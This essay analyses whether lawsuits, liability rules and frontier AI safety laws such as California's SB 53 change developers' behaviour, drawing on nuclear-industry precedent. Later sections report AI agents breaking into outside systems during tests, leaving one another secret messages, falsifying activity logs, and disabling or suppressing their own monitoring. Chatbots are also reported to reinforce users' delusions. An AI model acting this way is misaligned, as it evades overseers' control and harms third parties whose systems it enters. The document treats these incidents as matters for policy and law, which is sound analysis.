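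The liability cap weakens each operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, much as having few assets would. The pool partly offsets this by giving all operators a financial interest in one another's safety. But operators owe the same amount per reactor no matter how careful they have been, so the pool by itself doesn't reward good practice.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The owner therefore lost far more than it could have saved by neglecting safety. AI developers have less to lose from an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI lost neither its data centres nor its models.

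Within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Teams that included staff from other companies visited each plant about every two years and graded it. INPO kept the grades from the public but announced them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also used the grades in setting premiums.

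*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title refers to nuclear companies' fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to either.

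Rees also describes how INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its executives, and the chief executive soon left. INPO's inspectors knew the plant well, but they had much more influence once the regulator had shown that it would close the plant.

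Frontier developers could create a similar body, and they too share a reputation that one company could ruin. But most electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could teach a neighbouring company how to run a reactor without losing customers. An AI developer that explains its methods to a rival may lose its lead, so AI developers would need a clearer legal duty to share safety information.

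From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved. The new owners were still subject to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also lost money from many of the same faults that endanger the public, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can lose months of progress by stopping to fix a fault that its customers would never have noticed.

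## Have lawsuits changed what AI developers do?

Families have been suing AI companies over chatbots since 2024, so enough time has passed to compare the dates of the lawsuits with the changes the companies made afterward. States began suing in 2026, first over chatbots and then over agents that broke out of tests.

| Date | Legal step | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the maker of Character.AI | Announces limits on sexual chat with minors the same day |
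| December 2024 | A second lawsuit follows | Introduces a separate model for under-18s |
| May 21, 2025 | A judge lets Garcia's product claims proceed | Announces on October 29 that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | Publishes a post about users in distress the same day, and launches parental controls on September 29 |
| January 7, 2026 | A court filing shows that Garcia has settled | Files for bankruptcy on October 12 |
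| October 14, 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT | Points to existing protections and promises to improve them |
| November 16, 2026 | California sues OpenAI over its agents | Had already paused some training twice and extended its monitoring |

### Character.AI and its younger users

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. The company built its own language model but was never among the largest developers. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to one of the characters.

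In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia's complaints about the design were, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

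The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find anyone at fault.

The distinction between design and content affects which precautions are worth taking. A company worried about product liability has good reason to add age checks and reporting tools, because a plaintiff can easily argue that a product without them is defectively designed. It has less reason to change what the model says, although a negligence claim might still cover that.

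Garcia's complaint also bears on competition. By her account, Google refused in 2021 to release a chatbot that Character.AI's founders had built there, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI almost a year later. In August 2024 the company announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion to license its model, and Google hired the founders back. If this is right, Google's caution delayed such a product by perhaps a year or two, and the founders were well rewarded for going ahead.

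Character Technologies announced its first restrictions on the day of the lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes one of them, a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when the software detected words about self-harm. The separate model for under-18s came after a second lawsuit and critical press coverage, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

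The company made its largest change a year later. It announced the change on October 29, 2025, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by November 25 and that the company would limit their use until then, starting at two hours a day. Child safety advocates welcomed the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks and wider harms from chatbots.

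The defendants settled Garcia's case before trial, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, according to CNN's Clare Duffy. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the dispute. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, so other developers learned little about what care the law requires or how much they might owe for a failure.

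### Did the lawsuits bankrupt the company?

Character Technologies' chief executive blamed the company's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). By then Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also sued the company. Pennsylvania alleged that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a false licence number.

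The operating losses could have bankrupted the company even without lawsuits. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff. A year of such losses comes to about $100 million, the top of the range the company gave for its total liabilities.

The bankruptcy may also leave little for people with legal claims. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that on December 2, 2026, the company announced plans to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million. The total of $44.7 million is less than the lower estimate of its liabilities. A judge still has to approve the sales, and a hearing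 is set for December 7.

Character Technologies was therefore close to what economists call judgment-proof. It had raised $193 million in one funding round in 2023, but three years later it could not have paid most of a large damages award. Google was also a defendant in the Garcia case, which may have mattered more to the families than anything the start-up owned.

### *Raine* and ChatGPT's parental controls

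Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint says that ChatGPT had become his confidant. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the Raines also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used that technology when people asked for copyrighted material but not when they talked about self-harm. If a court found this true, it would fit fairly well with the theory that liability leads developers to take precautions, since copyright owners were already suing AI companies and had the money to continue.

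The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* claims strict product liability and negligence, for both the design and a failure to warn. Besides OpenAI and Sam Altman, it names ten unidentified investors as defendants. Courts rarely make investors pay for a company's torts. But if they did here, the people who press a start-up to grow quickly would bear some of the cost of its accidents.

OpenAI published its post about users in distress on the day the family sued. Three weeks later, Altman announced a system to estimate users' ages. He said ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with under-18s or flirt with them, and that OpenAI would notify parents or the authorities when necessary. On September 29, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

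A later lawsuit raises doubts about how well these measures work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody alerted them. The allegation is unproven, but parental controls work only if parents set them up, so they give less protection to children whose parents don't already suspect a problem.

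Private suits have multiplied. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), dated February 3, brings cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one coordinated proceeding. Some plaintiffs now represent people allegedly harmed through someone else's use of ChatGPT. One suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge allowed a separate case on behalf of the son's estate to continue alongside it. More than 30 other suits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

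The ChatGPT lawsuits have not visibly slowed OpenAI's releases, whereas mass litigation held back new medical devices. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while dozens of the suits were pending.

### Nine states sue over ChatGPT

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include product liability, negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, and the state wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General blames the harm on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

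One allegation in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI matches the behaviour that race models predict. Florida says that OpenAI moved the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* also reports the allegation that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. A trial could test this claim better than outside researchers can, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its managers testify. A settlement might keep that evidence private.

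On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They also say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and helps users plan violence, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relies on Reuters.

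The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to prove that a model is aligned. Depending on how strictly a judge read the condition, the order could effectively ban this work at OpenAI or make interpretability research very valuable to the company.

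Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that each state sued in its own court. OpenAI could therefore face conflicting orders. It might apply the strictest one everywhere, since maintaining a different ChatGPT for each state would be awkward.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) also reports that OpenAI offered to work with states on "realistic" rules for the whole industry.

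### California's suit over runaway agents

California sued OpenAI over a different danger, citing the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which agents entered outside systems during tests. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this is the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The case comes closest to the problem a legal backstop is supposed to solve, because the victims were outside OpenAI and not necessarily its customers.

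The state's first claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that its agents entered third-party systems without permission. The second is that the company's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. This claim lets the state argue about a risk to hospitals or banks before one is attacked.

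In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI reported more than 80 cases to state lawyers in which agents escaped its control during tests. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are company-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

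California asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, they would owe $400,000 in total, less than a thousandth of the computing cost of one frontier training run. But Californian courts have sometimes counted each misled consumer as a separate violation, and a million such consumers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

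The orders California is requesting may matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money it gained unfairly, and make its testing safe. An order about testing would resemble a mandatory standard, with a judge in place of a regulator, but it would bind only OpenAI. Pusateri complained that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint does not answer the allegation that OpenAI was careless, but it has some force as a point about competition. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, and an order that slowed only OpenAI would help them unless they feared being next.

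Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on California's claims or decided whether OpenAI created a public nuisance.

California built much of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that agents had disabled monitoring. A rival might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and revealing too little, so silence is legally risky too. A clear duty to report would be better than leaving each company to weigh these risks, because a company could no longer avoid lawsuits by being less open than its competitors.

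### Were the lawsuits the cause?

Safety announcements made on the day a lawsuit is filed are the weakest evidence that lawsuits change safety work. Character Technologies and OpenAI both made such announcements on the day a family sued. Engineers can't design and test a new safeguard in a day, so the companies must have begun the work earlier, perhaps because they expected the lawsuit or because reporters had called. The announcements may mainly be meant to influence news coverage.

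OpenAI also faced pressure from other sources in the summer of 2025. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 other attorneys general warned 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, about harm to children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbot companies, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. *Families sue AI firm after children's suicides* (News, 2025) places Altman's announcement on age estimation amid these events.

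Bonta and Delaware's attorney general also had influence over OpenAI because it wanted to restructure its business. They told its board that the plan was subject to their review, as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* explains, and urged the company to "amplify safety". By late September, Bonta was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to his concerns and to the Raine suit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Because OpenAI was seeking approval for a restructuring worth billions of dollars, it would have had reason to add parental controls even if the Raines had never sued.

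Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is better evidence that litigation had an effect. Its developer, Character Technologies, was not among the 12 companies that received the August letter, although the FTC inquiry did include it. eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that California had also just passed a law requiring chatbot safeguards. But that law didn't require companies to exclude minors, and the governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that might have done so. The company went further than the new law required while several families were suing it. It attributed the decision to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

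Even here, we can't separate the lawsuits from the laws, because the lawsuits helped bring the laws about. The Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the high-profile suits prompted California politicians to pass new chatbot bills. A lawsuit can therefore change incentives across the industry without a verdict, by showing legislators where the law is weak.

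The Hugging Face case suggests that litigation is not the main force behind companies' changes. If it were, we would expect companies to change most in the areas where plaintiffs were suing them. OpenAI launched its parental controls 34 days after the Raine suit. It disclosed the attack on July 21, 2026, and announced a pause in some reinforcement learning 28 days later. It later also halted its most advanced training and extended its monitoring. These changes look more burdensome than parental controls, and OpenAI made them before any state had sued over the attack.

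The prospect of a lawsuit may still have contributed. In August, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to City & State PA (2026). Lawyers usually make such a demand when they are considering a suit. Bonta served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Liability is supposed to work through this kind of expectation, before a court orders anything. But OpenAI also had to reassure customers, prospective investors and its own staff, and its researchers had just seen their containment fail.

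A convincing statistical test of whether lawsuits change developers' behavior would need many companies and kinds of harm, some with lawsuits and some without. Chatbot litigation so far covers a handful of companies over two years, during which the models also changed greatly. Internal records could be better evidence, for instance if they showed that managers approved parental controls only after a lawyer had estimated the damages.

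### Product features or safer models?

Most of the changes that followed the family lawsuits, such as age checks, time limits, pop-ups and alerts to parents, control access to a chatbot or add safeguards around the conversation without altering the model's parameters. Plaintiffs encourage such changes. Families who sued OpenAI in November 2025 asked it to end conversations about self-harm and alert emergency contacts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A judge can easily check whether a company has added such a feature, but would find it much harder to tell whether a model had become more reliable.

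Some changes were made to the model itself. Character Technologies gave under-18s a separate version with narrower limits. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company built this version to prevent romantic or suggestive exchanges. That is a modest improvement in robustness if the limits hold when a teenager tries to get round them. Less than a year later, the company removed minors from open-ended chat. It may have decided that it could not make the model safe enough for them, or that excluding them was cheaper than trying.

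In October 2025, OpenAI said it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. This change in the model's behaviour may be large, but OpenAI chose both the standard for judging responses and the test. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the company also described this work in its response to lawsuits over suicides and delusions.

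The attorneys general have pressed more directly for changes to training than most families have. In December 2025, 42 of them objected to "sycophantic and delusional" answers, which flatter users or confirm false beliefs. An age check cannot remove this tendency, because it comes partly from training on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Reducing it could make a chatbot less appealing, so liability would give developers a reason to make a safety improvement that competition discourages.

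None of this has advanced interpretability much so far. A plaintiff can win by showing that a safeguard was missing, without explaining why the model gave a harmful answer. The work on OpenAI's agents came closer to the technical problems of frontier safety, but it consisted mainly of better isolation and monitoring, which limit what a misbehaving model can do without explaining why it misbehaved.

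### What investors would need to know

Legal risk could also affect developers through their investors. Companies publicly traded in the United States must disclose their main risks and important lawsuits. Microsoft's annual reports, for example, have warned that flaws in AI systems could lead to legal liability and regulatory action. Such warnings are weak evidence of a change in conduct, because lawyers include them partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits.

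The accounts can be more revealing, because US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If OpenAI set aside billions of dollars for the ChatGPT cases in its first public accounts, investors would have a direct reason to ask what it was doing to prevent more of them. If it set aside almost nothing, that might mean that its lawyers expect to win, or only that they cannot yet estimate the loss.

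## What do AI safety laws require, and have they changed what developers do?

The states suing OpenAI rely mainly on consumer protection, liability and nuisance law, which predates frontier AI. Legislatures have also begun to write laws specifically for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Connecticut adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In Europe, the AI Act covers many uses of AI and sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

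The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations (calculations such as additions or multiplications). California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards this threshold, as well as the original training run. The European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

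| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
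| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Much the same, but describe safeguards "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit and a 72-hour deadline for incidents | January 1, 2027 for company disclosures and a ban on false statements, January 1, 2028 for most other duties | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
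| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 for new models, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California entries follow the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois entries follow National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European penalty and the date the Commission gained its enforcement powers come from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

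Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of the US AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Illinois, so the strictest state rule may in practice apply nationwide.

### How large are the fines?

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer becomes "large", and about 0.2 percent of the computing cost of one frontier training run. The European maximum grows with the company. At a turnover of €500 million, 3 percent is €15 million. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion, and 3 percent of that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum.

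In the earlier example, a developer gained $180 million by breaking a rule that required a $100 million precaution. If that precaution were part of the developer's published framework, California would have to prove 180 separate violations to remove the gain, or 360 if the developer had only a 50% chance of getting caught. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether a year of unmonitored training runs is one violation or hundreds.

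Both California and New York lowered their penalties during negotiations. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature had passed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million before it agreed with the governor on $1 million and $3 million.

Fines are only part of the deterrent. A proven violation would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful, and courts may consider a statute when deciding what care was reasonable. But a company that could gain a month's lead over its rivals by risking a $1 million penalty would have little financial reason to wait.

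### Do the laws set a level of safety?

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it then needs, protection against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify how well the safeguards must work. A developer could comply with a framework that accepts a great deal of risk, provided it followed that framework.

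Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises California's law for requiring companies to disclose their intentions but not to demonstrate that their precautions work. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this feature, arguing that researchers have not agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour, so lawmakers should first collect the information they need to write better ones. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly argues that acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave the public exposed, so the law is meant to generate evidence in the meantime.

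That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but someone has to check what companies disclose. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to do this and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

The whistleblower provisions therefore matter more than they appear to. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, but employees can bring retaliation cases themselves, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. An employee has to show only that a protected disclosure contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way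 for other reasons. However, the new protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. A product engineer who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors from the new protections.

Illinois comes closer to real verification by requiring annual independent audits, which National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes as a first for any state. Auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts. They will judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency will receive the findings, and the public will see a redacted report.

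TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. Gallagher worries that an audit against an undemanding framework will be too easy to pass. Both concerns arise because the law requires audits but there is no common standard for them. Even so, an auditor could find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, while outsiders now often have to guess from published documents.

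California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, to be able to shut a model down, and to undergo annual outside audits from January 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models in June 2025, but negotiators removed the ban before the governor signed the bill.

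The European law gives officials more authority over how companies manage risk than California's does, since Californian officials can mostly check only whether a company did what it said it would. In Europe, a company whose model poses systemic risk must reduce that risk, and the Commission can demand stronger safeguards or restrict the model's sale if it finds the company's efforts insufficient. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains one way to comply. Each company that signs the code still defines how much risk it will accept, but European officials can challenge that choice.

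None of these laws sets a minimum level of robustness or interpretability for frontier models. The AI Act requires robustness from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but that duty applies to the finished system. Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave, and this should encourage some robustness work. The European code mentions making a model's written reasoning more transparent as one possible safeguard but doesn't require it. Under SB 53, a developer may promise interpretability research in its framework, but California could then fine it for not doing the research.

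### When a promise becomes binding

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. A company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, while one that promises only five and runs them all has complied. This gives developers a reason to leave ambitious promises out of their frameworks.

Anthropic seems to have responded in this way. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their rules, reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 but did not submit its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy.

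Having both an official framework and a voluntary policy may still be better than having a single document. If the law had applied to everything Anthropic promised, the company might have removed more from the voluntary policy. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the official framework. A voluntary promise that a company never intended to keep could violate this rule, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

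OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses its obligations under SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The existence of these frameworks is poor evidence that the law changed anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted one before California passed SB 53, and Gallagher cites a finding that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, the year before the law took effect. The legislature noted in the statute that publishing a framework was already industry practice. The law may matter more for future entrants, and it makes abandoning a framework entirely harder for existing developers. A developer can weaken its framework, but must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30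 days.

Leading developers were also reporting on new models long before SB 53. They released "system cards" describing a model's tests and risks, and the law accepts such a card as the required report. Any effect of the law on these reports would therefore be in their contents.

### Did OpenAI follow its new framework?

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of OpenAI's older framework (Fortune, 2026). A law that makes companies follow rules they wrote themselves will produce many such disputes, because each company also claims to know what its rules meant.

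The group's later allegation requires less interpretation. In its May framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is supposed to assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

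OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It published assessments under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level. The public can arguably learn as much about cyberattacks from that rating as from a tier, but there is no similar rating for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, with their results.

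OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, or at most $12 million if it treated each missing category as a violation. Either sum is small compared with the cost of delaying Astra. But if OpenAI had already done the assessments, publishing twelve risk tiers would have cost it very little, so competition doesn't obviously explain the omission.

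California brought the most important state case over frontier safety so far under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK. The attorney general did not sue under SB 53's penalty provisions, perhaps because SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework, while the older laws allow a judge to order changes in testing.

California also has a financial interest in the industry it regulates. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued, but this financial interest could make officials hesitate to demand a long halt in development.

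### The attack that California did not need to hear about

SB 53's incident reports are supposed to warn the government when something goes seriously wrong. The reporting system had its first major test when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and one of its officials said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI had chosen to let in.

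The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
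4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

The attack clearly did not fit the first three, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The fourth is less clear. METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test they were taking to measure hacking skills, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Officials could still have concluded that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute gives no method for deciding that.

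The late amendments account for part of the gap because they limited some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. This largely defeats the purpose of collecting warnings. If agents break into a hospital's network and leave before anyone notices, the regulator would want to hear about it, because the next group may stay and cause harm.

Other incidents also fell outside the law or reached governments late. Mission Local mentions intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models and a previously undisclosed case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped in such cases, because its law defines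 critical incidents much as California's does.

Agents used inside OpenAI have also suppressed alerts and disabled their own monitoring, as the Associated Press notes in its account of the state's lawsuit. This behavior occurred during ordinary work, so it comes closer to the fourth category than the Hugging Face attack did. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, California must publish anonymous yearly totals of the reports filed, but these won't show how many incidents companies should have reported.

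A second provision might have given officials earlier notice. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. But a company that never assessed the danger of unmonitored test agents would have nothing to send. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

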